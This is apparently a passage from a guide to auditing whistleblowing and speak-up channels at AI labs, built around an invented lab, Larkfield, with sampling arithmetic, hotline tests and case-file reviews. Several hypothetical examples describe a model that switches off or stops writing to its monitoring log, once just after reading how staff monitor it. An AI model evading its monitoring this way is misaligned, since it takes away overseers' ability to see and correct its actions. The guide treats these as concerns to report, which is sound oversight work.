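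A lab's refusal to share a case file limits what the auditor can conclude, though it doesn't prove that the lab mishandled the case. Suppose a lab had 40 safety cases and withheld six. The auditor reads the other 34 and finds that the lab mishandled two, or about 6%. If the lab handled all six withheld cases properly, the true rate is two in 40, or 5%. If it mishandled all six, the rate is eight in 40, or 20%. The auditor should report the full range of 5% to 20%.

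If the six are also the most serious cases, even the range is too generous. The auditor can report how the lab handled minor concerns, but cannot conclude that the channel works when a concern threatens a launch. The conclusion should state this at the start, because a director who reads only the summary might otherwise take "two exceptions in 34 cases" for a good result.

### What the audit covers

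An auditor can miss the worst delays by selecting only cases that the company opened or closed during the audit period. An audit of 2026 would then leave out a report from 20 November 2025 that was still open in February 2027, although the person who made it waited all of 2026 for an answer. The auditor should include every case that was open at any time in the period. The period should also cover at least one major release, when a late report can do the most harm.

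The list of channels should include the hotline, the web form, the designated officers, the address for accounting complaints and any way to write directly to a director. Staff may know of others that the compliance team has forgotten. The scope should name each legal entity and office, and cover contractors even where SB 53 doesn't protect them. If an outside company runs the hotline, the auditor needs a contractual right to examine its records. Giles recommends that internal auditors also review how the company chose the provider and monitors its performance.

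Informal reports are harder to define, because a lab may not count a warning in a chat forum or an informal inquiry to the Responsible Scaling Officer as a report. The auditor should include such messages if the writer described a danger to someone whose job was to act on it, but count them separately from formal reports, because different rules may apply. Searching everyone's private messages would frighten the people the channel is meant to help, so the auditor can instead search company-wide forums for warnings about particular incidents and invite staff to submit other messages.

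Internal auditors also have to consider the Institute of Internal Auditors' *Organizational Behavior Topical Requirement* (2025), which takes effect on 15 December 2026 and sets a minimum standard for auditing how people behave at work. They must record their reasons for leaving out any part of it. The institute's *Organizational Behavior Topical Requirement User Guide* (2025) suggests reviewing confidentiality, protection from retaliation and feedback to people who did not report anonymously. An auditor who relied on the guide alone could overlook that SB 53 requires monthly updates for anonymous reporters as well.

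### Findings about the people in charge

The auditor and the board should agree on who will receive sensitive findings before anyone knows whom the findings concern. Under the Standards, the head of internal audit should report misconduct by senior management to the board, and a concern about the board's chair to the entire board. Telling the entire board prevents the chair from suppressing the finding, but it also warns the chair, who might then influence witnesses or destroy records. The other directors should therefore hear of the concern first and secure the evidence.

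A lab could adopt these rules:

| Person implicated | First recipients | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | The independent directors | They meet without the chief executive, even if he or she sits on the board |
| General counsel | The chair of the board committee and its own outside lawyer | The legal department does not review the draft or rule on privilege |
| A director, including the chair | All the other directors | They secure the records before telling the person |
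| Head of internal audit | The chair of the board committee | The outside reviewer or a member of the audit team reports directly |

Management should still be able to correct factual errors. If it disagrees with a finding, the Standards let both sides state their positions in the final report, and the auditor does not have to change the finding without a valid reason. An implicated executive can respond in the same way, but the committee should decide which parts of the draft that person sees and when.

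### A danger that nobody has dealt with

An auditor may discover that a problem reported in a closed case is still dangerous. The Standards generally require the head of internal audit to raise an unacceptable risk with the responsible managers, then with senior management, and then with the board if it remains unresolved. These steps could take weeks. If the auditor reads the Larkfield engineer's report on a Tuesday and the model launches on Friday, then that same Tuesday the warning has to reach the board committee's chair and a decision-maker who did not dismiss the finding.

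The auditor's message only needs to say that the engineer described a model disabling its monitoring, and that the only person who assessed her report was responsible for the launch date. The auditor does not have to establish whether the model is dangerous. The message should leave out anything that identifies the engineer unless she agrees to include it. The auditor should ask for a written decision before the launch, and go to all the other directors if none arrives by Thursday. The company should still decide whether to delay, because an auditor who made that decision could not later audit it independently.

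Telling the board about a danger is an ordinary part of an auditor's work. Giles gives the example of Cynthia Cooper, head of internal audit at the telecoms company WorldCom, who uncovered a huge accounting fraud and reported it to the audit committee. *Time* magazine honoured her as a whistleblower in 2002, but Giles thinks she was doing normal internal audit work in extraordinary circumstances.

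If the board ignores the warning, the auditor may have to consider going to a regulator. The Chartered IIA cites professional guidance that an auditor needs both substantial, credible evidence of wrongdoing and a legal, professional or ethical obligation to act before doing so. An outside reviewer has less protection than an employee in California because SB 53 doesn't cover contractors, so the reviewer's contract should expressly permit disclosures to the Attorney General and other competent authorities without the lab's consent.

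## Test whether staff know, trust and can use the channel

Some staff may never have heard of the speak-up channel. Others may be afraid to use it, or find that the web form doesn't load. An auditor can check for these problems before opening a case file, starting with the agreements people sign when they join and leave.

### Read what staff have signed

In May 2024, Vox reported on the restrictive non-disparagement terms in OpenAI's exit agreements. Sam Altman apologised, and the company began releasing former staff from those terms the same month. On 1 July, OpenAI whistleblowers wrote to the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, about a complaint they had filed over the company's employment, severance, non-disparagement and nondisclosure agreements. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, which summarised a Washington Post report, they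 wrote that workers could have faced penalties for raising concerns with federal regulators, and that the agreements made workers waive their right to whistleblower compensation.

OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. That August, Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman asking for copies of any revised agreements. He also asked how many employees had sought OpenAI's permission since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether the company had given it.

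The whistleblowers' allegations and OpenAI's reply don't necessarily conflict, because a company's policy can protect a disclosure that one of its contracts appears to forbid. Someone deciding whether to call a regulator will probably give more weight to the contract she signed than to the policy. The auditor therefore needs every version of each agreement that still binds anyone, including former staff, and a sample of signed copies in case lawyers negotiated changes. For each agreement, the auditor notes whom the signer may tell without permission, whether she has to inform the company, and what she could lose. Equity documents need particular care, since the threat of losing vested shares can keep someone quiet even if no clause mentions safety.

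Changing the template doesn't release people who signed the old one. Suppose Larkfield dropped its non-disparagement clause in June 2025, after 60 people had left under the earlier version, and sent release letters to 45 of them. The other 15 may still be bound, or believe they are, and they may know about problems that current staff don't.

Many agreements forbid almost all disclosure and then add, several pages later, that nothing in them prevents a report to the authorities. Employees may misunderstand this even if a lawyer would find it acceptable. The auditor can give the agreement to a few employees and ask whether they could contact the California Attorney General without telling the company. The auditor can also ask Grassley's question about permission. If the legal department has received requests for permission to contact the authorities, at least some employees thought they needed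 it.

### Soltes's test of company hotlines

Reading the policy won't show whether a phone line works. In 2017, Soltes sent four enquiries about possible misconduct to nearly 250 companies (*The Difficulty of Being Good*, 2018). He had randomly selected 250 from a list of 685 large and medium-sized US companies.

One enquiry was about a city council member who wanted to use the company's car park for his child's school and might later influence zoning decisions that affected the company. Another was about a request to hold back invoices. The other two were about a colleague photographed at a neo-Nazi rally and a manager who assigned a client to staff willing to drink with him.

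Soltes asked compliance officers from outside the sample to review his drafts. They found the first versions too precise and well formatted, so he made them more casual. He also phrased each one as a request for guidance about something that might become misconduct. This gave the company a reason to reply and made it unlikely to start a costly investigation, which his university's lawyers were concerned about. He submitted the enquiries only online because phone operators recorded the same account in very different ways. During a pilot, one phone line had cut him off twice, after 11 and 13 minutes.

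He separately checked whether the phone lines and websites worked. One company in five had at least one obstacle to reporting, such as a disconnected number, a link to the wrong page or an email address that bounced. He could not test 19 companies because they kept the details behind a staff login or similar barrier, so the true share may be higher. At one company, the employee who answered the hotline told him he had the wrong number. She then used caller ID to call him back and offered to take an anonymous report. Another company's anonymous email address accepted messages only from company accounts.

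Companies did better at replying. *Paper Versus Practice* (Soltes, 2020), the published version of the study, reports that about 10% did not respond within the two weeks Soltes allowed. This is evidence against the view that companies set up hotlines and then ignore them.

But a prompt reply can be wrong. Of the 46 companies that answered the car park question without asking for more information, about half said yes and half said no. Two companies referred the invoice enquiry to human resources, as if it concerned only a disagreement with a supervisor and not possible accounting manipulation.

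The study probably overstates how well companies in general perform, because large ones are more likely to have a compliance department. It also can't show how a company would handle a concern that takes technical knowledge to understand. Soltes suggests that many hotlines work at first and then stop working because nobody maintains them. If he is right, a lab should repeat the test whenever it changes its provider or redesigns its website.

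### Submit test reports at a lab

Labs can borrow much of this design, and Anthropic has already promised to test its hotline. The auditor should begin with checks that don't require making up a concern, such as calling every number and opening every link from a personal phone outside the company's network, in each country where the lab has staff. The caller can ask whether she may report anonymously and then say she will call back, as Soltes did. These checks take a few minutes, so someone could do them every month.

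A test report, meaning a fictitious concern, needs more preparation:

1. The chair of the board committee that receives the audit approves the test in writing and appoints a controller. The controller knows the dates, has no role in handling reports and can stop the test at any hour. A lawyer checks the wording against local law and the hotline provider's contract.
2. A technical specialist writes the scenario, and a compliance officer from another company checks that it reads like a real report. It asks for guidance and accuses nobody. For example, it might ask who needs to know if a model stopped writing to its monitoring log during a test and the team plans to rerun the test without mentioning it.
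3. The auditor submits the report and records the time of the acknowledgement, the first reply from a person and each transfer. The auditor also keeps the text as sent, as the operator recorded it and as the final recipient read it, and notes any attempt to find out who sent it.
4. The controller ends the test when someone competent to judge the concern has received it, or after two weeks. The controller ends it at once if anyone is about to question staff, divert engineers, delay a release or notify the state.
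5. The controller tells the handlers within one working day of the end. The lab will already have told all staff that such tests take place during the year, without giving dates, and it later publishes a short summary of the results.

The scenario should contain one detail that its seriousness depends on. For example, the report might say that the log stopped just after the model read a file describing how staff monitor it. An operator without technical training could easily leave this out, and the recipient would then read about an ordinary software fault. Comparing the three texts shows where the detail was lost. This test matters most for phone lines, because Soltes's operators varied so much.

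If the auditor sends too many test reports, handlers might dismiss a real warning as another test. At a lab that receives 20 real reports a year, adding ten tests would make one report in three fictitious. Two or three tests a year are enough, and none should be sent while the team is dealing with a serious case. Handlers should treat every report as real until the controller says otherwise. The lab also needs to remove the tests from its statistics. It shouldn't use them to discipline individual handlers, because they might then look for signs of a test instead of reading the report.

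A few tests can't establish that the channel is reliable. If it loses one report in five, three tests will all succeed about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). A failed test is more informative, because the auditor can find out where the report went and whether real reports went the same way.

### Try to identify the sender

The auditor can also use a test report to check anonymity safely. With the board committee's permission, the lab's security staff can try to work out who sent it, which they must never do with a real report. The auditor submits one version from a company laptop in the office, another from the same laptop at home and a third from a personal phone on a mobile network. The security staff then list everything they found about each.

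They may find traces in several places:

- Metadata, the information that accompanies a message, can include the time, the network address and the name of the person who created an attached document.
- Single sign-on, the one login that opens all of a company's tools, records who visited the form even if the form doesn't ask for a name. The same is true of an intranet page that lists the hotline number.
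- Monitoring software on a company laptop may log the websites someone visits or take pictures of the screen. Putting the form on an outside provider's server does not prevent this.
- Access logs can identify someone by timing. If a report arrives at 22:14 and only one person opened the test results that evening, at 22:05, the company hardly needs the network address.

Writing style is harder to hide, because a lab has years of its employees' messages and software that can compare texts. To measure the risk, the auditor could ask ten volunteers to describe the same invented concern, then have the security staff match the descriptions to the volunteers' earlier messages. Guessing would get about one right. If the security staff get six right, the channel shouldn't circulate reports in their original wording. Employees also need a warning against disguising their style with the company's own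 chatbot, which may keep a copy of the draft.

Even if the lab removes all these traces, the facts in a report can identify its author, especially in a small team. Suppose Larkfield has 1,500 employees and receives an anonymous report that a model switched off its log during a rerun on 9 March. Forty people had access to the test results, but only four knew about the rerun. Without other evidence, each of the four has a 25% chance of being the author. If one of them had objected to the test at a meeting, her manager might think her ten times as likely to have written the report as any of the others. The manager would then put the chance that she wrote it at 10 in 13, or 77%. If that estimate is right, there is still a 23% chance that the manager suspects the wrong person, so poor anonymity also puts people who reported nothing at risk.

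The intake officer can reduce this risk by describing the problem as a monitoring failure in a test that spring and requesting the results of all 30 tests from that period. An expert can then examine the rerun without anyone knowing which result prompted the request. But this takes time, and the vaguer description may make the problem sound less serious. The officer can ask the author through the case mailbox whether she accepts the risk of a more precise description. If she doesn't reply and the launch is days away, the officer may have to give the exact date to one expert and one decision-maker outside the author's management chain.

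In real cases, the auditor can measure this risk without identifying anyone. For each specific fact in the version of the report that the company circulated, whoever keeps the access records tells the auditor how many people knew it, but not their names. If only four people knew a fact and the report went to their manager unchanged, the company failed to protect the author, whether or not the manager guessed correctly.

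Some companies avoid these difficulties by asking for names. Soltes found that 13% of his sample discouraged anonymity, and that these companies were more likely to have the characteristics of firms with weak internal controls. Anonymous reports may also get less attention. *Anonymous Whistle-Blowing Systems Are Often Dysfunctional, New Research Finds* (University of New Hampshire, 2010) describes research in which audit committee members often chose not to investigate an anonymous allegation, but put significant resources into an identical one with a name attached. The Journal of Accountancy mentions similar findings from a study of 84 chief audit executives and their deputies.

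Such a bias would affect a large share of reports. Anonymous reports made up 56% of all cases in a benchmark by Safecall (2026), a hotline provider. The auditor can test for the bias by submitting two equivalent reports, one anonymous and one in a volunteer's name, and comparing the questions asked about each and the time spent on it.

### Interview and survey staff

Test reports show whether the channel works for someone who has decided to use it, but the auditor has to ask staff to find out whether they would. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has long done this at power stations, where it looks for a "chilled work environment", in which employees think their employer suppresses or discourages safety concerns.

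Under NRC's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R)* (2024), a team visits each plant every two years to examine how it finds and corrects problems and to check whether workers can raise concerns. If there are signs of trouble, a regional administrator can order a closer inspection, using the procedure in NRC's *Safety Culture/Safety-Conscious Work Environment Issue of Concern Followup* (2021).

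In the closer inspection, NRC inspectors pick workers at random from the organisation chart so that managers can't choose who speaks. They hold focus groups of 8 to 12 people from the same work group, which last about an hour, with one inspector leading and another taking notes. They aim to hear from 10–20% of each work group, and they meet supervisors separately. They also interview individuals for about half an hour each, including the managers involved and the head of the plant's employee concerns programme. Inspectors must complete training in moderating focus groups before they run one.

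Inspectors ask more about events than feelings. They ask whether anyone received a bad response after reporting a problem, and whether anyone said or did something that could discourage reporting. They ask about changes and heavy overtime in the last 18 months. They also ask how confident workers are that the company will deal with their concerns, and why. Inspectors report the answers only in aggregate, but anyone who wants a response to a particular concern can contact them privately.

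Most of these questions would work at a lab with small changes. For example, the auditor might ask about release deadlines instead of overtime. People may find it easier to describe what happened to a colleague than to admit their own fear. An outside interviewer is preferable because employees may be less frank with company staff than with a government inspector.

The NRC's 10–20% sampling rule suits a lab less well. In an evaluation team of 30, it would cover three to six people. Suppose a manager has discouraged three team members from raising concerns. A random sample of five would miss all three 57% of the time, and a sample of 15 would miss them 11% of the time. For the teams that test models and approve releases, the auditor should offer everyone an individual interview. In such a small team, colleagues in a focus group would also learn who had complained.

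A survey can reach the rest of the company, including contractors and remote staff. It should test knowledge directly, because people may say they know about the channel without being able to find it. The auditor can time how long a dozen employees take to find the form without help. The auditor can also ask employees what they would do if someone left their finding out of a report to the safety committee, to see whether they think of the channel when they might need it.

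High survey percentages can give false comfort. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered serious damage to the reactor vessel head. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Chillin' at the NRC* reports that in a survey commissioned by the plant's owner, 70% of the workforce felt free to raise concerns with management. The company had finished the hardware repairs by late 2003, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) kept the plant shut until the following spring because the company had not made enough progress on safety culture. In a later survey of the NRC's own staff, a similar share, 69%, were willing to use its formal dissent procedures.

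Low response rates make the figures even harder to interpret. Suppose 600 of Larkfield's 1,500 employees answer a survey and 510 of them, or 85%, say they trust the channel. The true figure for all staff could be anywhere from 34%, if none of the other 900 trust it, to 94%, if they all do. It is probably below 85%, because people who distrust the channel may well distrust the company's survey too. The auditor should also look at results by team, but withhold them for any group small enough for readers to identify individuals.

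### What AI lab employees have told outsiders

AIWI is the only group that has publicly tried to study this question across several labs. When it launched its 2025 campaign for published policies, it said that many of the current and former insiders it had interviewed did not know, understand or trust their company's internal reporting system. One felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. Another expected using official channels to bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. AIWI also had an acceptable impression of the system at at least one lab.

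These interviews show that some insiders hold such views, but not how many. AIWI's summary does not give the number of interviews or explain how AIWI chose the interviewees, and people who talk to an organisation that supports whistleblowers are probably more worried than their colleagues. The comments are still useful for planning an audit. An employee who is afraid to ask where the form is won't appear in any record of questions or reports, so the lab should let people read about the channel without asking anyone or logging in.

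In 2026, AIWI opened an anonymous survey, developed with Coventry University, to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The questions cover what concerns people could raise, what stops them from speaking up and how companies evaluate concerns. AIWI promises a report on the survey page, but the page has no results.

The results, when they appear, will need careful reading because respondents choose whether to take part and needn't say where they work. AIWI tries to exclude outsiders by recruiting through particular routes, asking questions that only insiders could answer and removing suspicious responses, but these steps don't make the respondents representative of lab employees. AIWI also says it will not compare or rank companies, so an auditor could not use the survey to decide whether one lab's staff are unusually fearful.

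The survey page also shows how hard it is to promise anonymity consistently. It advertises "no metadata collection", but explains further down that AIWI monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. This monitoring may not identify anyone, but a cautious employee who noticed both statements might close the page. The auditor should check a lab's own survey and reporting form for similar contradictions.

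People's willingness to speak up also depends on what happened after earlier reports. ACCA's *Effective speak-up arrangements for whistle-blowers* (2016), based largely on interviews with people who run such systems at four organisations, found that trust grows over time as staff see independent handlers and consistent responses. It warned that encouraging people to speak up without being able to respond reliably can harm both them and the organisation. Interviewers at a lab can ask staff to name something that changed because of a report. If nobody can, the lab may be fixing problems without telling anyone, in which case it could publish short anonymous summaries of what it did.

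### Interpret the number of reports

Managers often compare their number of reports with an industry benchmark. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 4,052 organisations that received 2.37 million reports in 2025. The median was a record 1.65 reports per 100 employees. At that rate, Larkfield would receive about 25 a year.

The comparison depends heavily on what a company counts. Organisations that recorded only web and hotline reports had a median of 1.06 per 100 employees, against 2.36 for those that also recorded concerns raised in person, by email and by other means. For Larkfield, those rates would mean 16 and 35 reports respectively. The middle 80% of organisations received between 0.3 and 13.6 reports per 100 employees, so Larkfield could receive five reports or 200 without being extreme.

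NAVEX leaves out organisations with fewer than ten reports, which distorts the comparison for small labs. A lab with 300 employees is included only if it receives at least ten reports, or 3.3 per 100 employees, which is twice the overall median. With six reports, its rate would be 2.0, still above the median, but it would be left out. Retail and healthcare companies contribute the most reports, and workplace conduct is the largest category. The benchmark is therefore almost no help in estimating how many model safety concerns a lab should expect, because a lab could match it exactly with complaints about managers alone.

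A high number of internal reports isn't necessarily a bad sign. Stubben and Welch found in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* that companies with more internal reports had fewer and smaller government fines and material lawsuits. According to Security Magazine, companies that used their hotlines more paid 20.4% less in total settlements, and companies that used them actively had 46% fewer negative news stories. The researchers used data from NAVEX, which sells reporting systems and so benefits from the finding.

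Reports may well have helped these companies fix problems before anyone sued. But the study shows a correlation, which could arise because companies with competent, approachable managers attract more reports and also break fewer laws. If a badly run company copied only a well-run company's hotline, it might get more reports and just as many lawsuits. A lawsuit could also make a company defensive, leading its staff to stop reporting. And the correlation might not hold for a lab's most serious danger, which may never have led to a fine or a lawsuit at any company.

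A low number is ambiguous too. NRC inspectors treat a lack of self-reported problems in one part of a plant as a possible sign that people there set the threshold for reporting too high. At a lab, it could also mean that staff are afraid, that they don't know about the channel, or that they settle their concerns openly with colleagues. Other evidence can help to separate these explanations:

| Explanation | Evidence from staff | Evidence from records |
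|---|---|---|
| They don't know about the channel | They can't find the form, or think it is only for harassment and fraud | Few visits to the page; more reports after a reminder |
| They are afraid | They know where the form is but say they would not use it, or describe what happened to a colleague | Reports fall after a dismissal or a manager's remark; concerns appear in exit interviews but in no ticket or case |
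| They debate concerns openly | They give examples of disagreeing with a manager by name and getting an answer | Minutes and tickets record objections, the replies to them and some changed decisions |

Page-visit records should contain only totals, because tracking individual visitors would frighten people. More than one explanation can be true in the same company, so the auditor should make the comparison team by team.

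Suppose Larkfield's evaluation and infrastructure teams both went a year without filing a speak-up report. The evaluation team's launch review minutes record 14 objections, two of which delayed a release, and everyone interviewed can find the form. The infrastructure team's minutes record no objections. Five of its eight members say they would not use the channel, and three of them mention a manager who joked about finding out who had written the last report. The auditor has no reason to worry about the evaluation team's lack of reports, but should present the infrastructure team's as evidence of fear and check its closed tickets for concerns members chose not to press.

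## Test how reports are sorted, investigated and closed

The auditor can judge how a company handled a report by reading the case file from start to finish. Two published guides help show what a good file contains. *Whistleblowing management systems* (2021), the International Organization for Standardization's standard ISO 37002, divides the work into receiving, assessing and addressing reports, and then concluding cases. ISO reviewed it in 2026 and kept it in force. *Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Terracol, 2022) sets out principles written for Transparency International, an anti-corruption organisation.

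Both guides are voluntary, so the auditor should report a departure from either one as a weakness, and as a breach only if a law or the lab's own policy requires what the guide recommends.

### Follow the file step by step

The auditor reads the documents in date order and considers what the handler knew at each point.

| Step | What the auditor inspects | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
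| Receipt | The reporter's own words and the time they arrived | Only a handler's summary survives |
| Acknowledgement | The message and its date | No message, or one that gives the reporter no way to reply |
| Conflict check | A dated note on everyone who will read or assess the report | A ticked box, or a check made after the accused manager had seen the case |
| Triage | The label, the urgency and the reasons for both | A label without reasons; a severity score copied from an old ticket |
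| Assignment | The investigator's skills, authority and date of acceptance | A case that waits in a shared queue with no owner |
| Investigation | Terms of reference, interview notes, logs and test results | Interviews with the accused team and no attempt to get the logs |
| Finding | A conclusion on each allegation, with the evidence for it | One verdict on a report that made three allegations |
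| Corrective action | An owner, a deadline and proof that the fix works | "Team reminded of procedure" and nothing more |
| Closure | Written reasons and a second person's approval | A closed case with unfinished actions that nobody is tracking |
| Feedback | The final message and any reply from the reporter | "Your case is closed", with no finding |

Triage deserves the closest attention because a mistake there affects every later step. Vandekerckhove, who led the working group that wrote ISO 37002, says in *Whistleblowing Management Systems and Speak-Up Cultures* (2026) that the purpose of triage is to find the best way to follow up a report, not to decide whether to investigate it. When handlers treat triage as a filter, their files tend to record why they rejected a report but not what they did to understand it.

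Triage may also call for urgent measures. Whistlelink's *Guidance for Assessing Reports of Wrongdoings* (2023), a software vendor's checklist, includes checking whether the company needs to suspend any activity at once or secure evidence before someone deletes it. At a lab, the evidence might be a test log that the system overwrites after 30 days. If the handler takes five weeks to ask for it, the investigator may never establish what happened. The auditor should look for an instruction to preserve the relevant logs and model versions, dated within a day or so of the report.

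Terracol recommends that each investigation have written terms of reference that set out the scope, the methods and the skills required. She also recommends treating the result as preliminary until the reporter has had a chance to comment on it. This is especially useful for a technical concern, because the reporter may notice that the investigator repeated the wrong test. If the findings contain confidential details about colleagues, the lab can show the reporter only the technical part.

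A lab may need to fix a problem even when the investigator doesn't substantiate the report. Suppose a reporter believes that a model's monitoring log failed during a test, and an expert finds that the log worked throughout but that nobody had read it for two months. Terracol would have the lab fix this weakness whether or not it found wrongdoing. The auditor can then check that somebody now reads the log.

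### Errors peculiar to AI safety concerns

A file can contain all these documents even if the investigators asked the wrong question. Suppose an engineer writes that her manager shouted at her for asking to repeat a cyber test, and then dropped her from the launch review. The intake officer labels the report a personnel dispute. Human resources interviews both people and the manager apologises, but nobody repeats the test.

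Fotaki, Kenny and colleagues describe a similar problem from their research at four organisations in *Designing and Implementing Effective Speak-up Arrangements*. Compliance staff had passed concerns to an HR specialist because they saw nothing in them relevant to compliance. When the specialist looked into them, compliance issues emerged that the employee had not mentioned at first. The guide also cites research in which at least half of speak-up reports did not concern wrongdoing, which may explain why handlers are quick to see reports as grievances.

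When a report's scope is mixed or unclear, Terracol recommends that the channel the reporter chose keep it and bring in other departments where necessary. The reporter's wishes matter too. INWO, the officer who oversees whistleblowing in Scotland's health service, describes in *Learning from casework* how some health boards seemed reluctant to use the whistleblowing procedure for eligible concerns even when the person asked for it, while some people felt pushed into using it.

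The auditor can test for this error by covering every sentence about how people behaved and reading what remains. If what remains describes a problem with a model, test or safeguard, the file should contain a technical assessment as well as any personnel inquiry.

Handlers can also mistake a factual warning for a policy disagreement. "We release models too quickly" is an opinion, and a handler may reasonably send it to the people who set release policy, but "The committee approved this release using results from an older version of the model" is a claim that someone could check in an hour. The label also affects timing at a company such as OpenAI, whose policy puts safety concerns on a separate track with no deadlines.

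A correctly labelled case can still go to an investigator who doesn't know what evidence to ask for. For example, a lawyer might accept a slide showing that a model failed every task in a dangerous-capability test, while a specialist would ask for the individual transcripts, because a model may get the same score whether it lacked the ability or the test software crashed. In its guidance on internal investigations, ISO (2023) lists competence as a principle alongside independence and impartiality. The auditor's own specialist can read the report, write down what evidence would settle the question, and only then check whether the investigator obtained it.

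Members of the accused team can hand over data and answer factual questions about a test, but someone outside the team has to assess the answers. WeMoral's *ISO 37002*, a vendor's summary, says the standard calls for an independent or external investigator when a company cannot ensure impartiality internally. For each expert opinion, the auditor should establish whom the expert reported to when giving it and whether the expert had designed or approved the test. The file should include the raw results so that another expert can check the opinion.

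Many companies may be poorly prepared for such conflicts. Vandekerckhove analysed answers from 126 organisations that had used his online self-assessment tool. About 65% had a list of people authorised to deal with cases, and 77% of those could adapt it to avoid a conflict of interest, which is about half of all the organisations. The organisations chose to use the tool and nobody verified their answers, so the figure is only a rough guide.

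Another error is to close a case because nobody broke a written rule. New model behaviour is especially likely to fall outside existing rules. ISO defines wrongdoing as "action(s) or omission(s) that can cause harm", which includes harm that has not happened yet, and lists breaches of law or policy as examples. But in Vandekerckhove's sample, 15% of organisations accepted only reports about breaches of law, and another 30% accepted only reports about breaches of their code of conduct.

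At a lab with such a narrow policy, a handler who closes the case may be applying the policy correctly, in which case the auditor should criticise the policy. If the lab's policy covers any risk of harm, as OpenAI's does, the handler was wrong to close the case.

Handlers may also close a case as too vague when they could have asked the reporter for more detail. An anonymous reporter might write only that "the biology results for the spring model aren't what the board was told". The reporter has identified a model, a subject and a document, so a handler could compare the test results with the board paper without further help. Vandekerckhove notes that any report can lead to evidence, though a report is never evidence in itself.

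The auditor should read the questions the handler sent through the case mailbox. A request like "Please provide further details" is hard for the reporter to answer safely, while "Is the problem in the test or in how someone described the score?" can be answered in a few words that reveal little about the reporter. The auditor should also check how long the handler waited before closing the case.

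A reporter who doesn't reply hasn't necessarily lost interest. Fotaki and colleagues found that people often report from an email account created for the purpose and then don't check it. The lab should therefore keep the mailbox open after closing a case, and reopen the case if the reporter returns with new evidence.

### Decide how many files to read

Suppose Larkfield, the invented lab, closed 40 speak-up cases in a year and labelled eight of them as safety concerns. To test the labels, the auditor needs to read the files without knowing how Larkfield classified them. A colleague first removes the label, the closing code and the name of the department that handled each case, because any of these could reveal the classification. The auditor then counts a report as a safety concern if it describes how a model, a test or a safeguard could lead to harm.

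The auditor finds 12 safety concerns, including the eight that Larkfield had labelled as such. Of the other four, handlers had labelled two as personnel disputes, one as a policy disagreement and one as an IT complaint. Larkfield had therefore mislabelled a third of its safety concerns.

An auditor who read only the eight labelled cases would have found none of the four. Sampling the other 32 files would have helped, though less than one might expect. If the auditor reads ten of them at random, 22 remain unread. The chance that one particular mislabelled file is among the unread ones is 22 in 32. If it is, 21 of the other 31 files are also unread, and the same reasoning applies to the remaining two mislabelled files:

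P(10 files miss all four) = 22/32 × 21/31 × 20/30 × 19/29 ≈ 0.20

P(20 files miss all four) = 12/32 × 11/31 × 10/30 × 9/29 ≈ 0.014

With a sample of ten, the auditor would miss all four of Larkfield's mislabelled files about one time in five, and wrongly conclude that there were none. A sample of 20 reduces this to 1.4%, but it would include all four only about 13% of the time. If Larkfield had mislabelled just one file, a sample of 20 would miss it 12 times in 32 (37.5%). The auditor can't know in advance how many files are mislabelled, and even one may contain an important warning.

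Larkfield's auditor should therefore read every file. At an hour each, the 32 files would take about four working days, which is little time given the harm that one of them might describe.

Reading every file may be impractical at a company with hundreds of cases. If four of 400 files were mislabelled, the auditor would have to read about 210 at random to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. A better approach is to read every file that mentions a model or a test, and every file from a team that builds, tests or releases models. The auditor can then sample the rest at random and report the chance of having missed something. Random sampling alone works well for common faults, such as late acknowledgements, because the auditor only needs to estimate how often they occur.

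Whether a report describes a safety concern is partly a matter of judgement, so a second reader should classify the files separately and the auditor should report any disagreements. For example, if the second reader thinks the IT complaint was only an IT complaint, the auditor should report that Larkfield mislabelled three or four cases.

### Check the dates of each case

One of Terracol's review questions is whether the average time to follow up on a report and give feedback is three months or less. A company could answer yes even if one case took much longer. For example, if nine cases take 20 days each and the tenth takes 300, the average is 48 days.

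Averages based on closed cases also leave out open cases, so a lab could improve its figures by never closing its hardest ones. Comparing the number of reports received in a year with the number closed doesn't solve the problem. An interviewee at an engineering company told Fotaki and colleagues that if 100 cases arrive in a year and the company closes 60, the 60 may include cases from earlier years.

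The auditor can take all the reports that arrived in one quarter and check the status of each one 30 and 90 days after it arrived. Suppose 12 reports arrived between January and March. The lab closed nine of them within 90 days, taking 25 days on average. The other three were still open at 90 days, and two of those were safety concerns that no expert had read. A chart of closed cases would show the 25-day average but leave out the three open reports.

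Compliance Chief 360's *Internal Audit’s Role in Assuring Whistleblower Hotlines Are Effective* recommends measuring the time until the first response and the time until the company acts or closes the case. For safety concerns, auditors also need the date when someone able to judge the report first read it. Suppose a report arrives on 5 March and the system acknowledges it automatically the same day. An expert first opens it on 14 April, and the lab closes the case on 20 April. The two recommended measures would show an immediate response and a 46-day case, but not the 40 days before anyone competent read the report.

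These dates should come from the system's own time stamps, because handlers can type a later date of receipt into a form. If an outside provider runs the hotline, the auditor can compare the provider's time stamps with the lab's.

Missed deadlines appear to be common. In Vandekerckhove's sample, 55% of organisations said they always acknowledged a report within the EU directive's seven-day limit, and 44% said they gave further feedback within three months. Another 45% gave it only at the end of the process, however long that took. Some organisations in the sample were outside the EU, so the directive may not bind them.

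The auditor should compare each monthly update that SB 53 requires with the case record for the same month, because an update can be punctual but uninformative. Suppose a reporter receives "Your report remains under review" in April, May and June. According to the case record, an expert reproduced the fault in May and the lab changed the test in June. All three updates arrived on time, but the June update omitted the change to the test, which the law required the lab to report.

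If little happened during the month, the lab should say so in its update and explain why, for example because it is still looking for an independent expert. If it has to withhold details, such as a colleague's punishment, Terracol says the lab should explain why the feedback is limited.

### Look for cases that disappeared or were never recorded

Reading every file in the system won't reveal a case that someone has removed. Most case management systems keep an audit log, an automatic record of who changed what and when. The auditor needs the log for the whole audit period, and ideally the software provider should export it, not the people who handle the cases. The log should include every deletion, merger and reopening, and every change to a label, an owner or a date.

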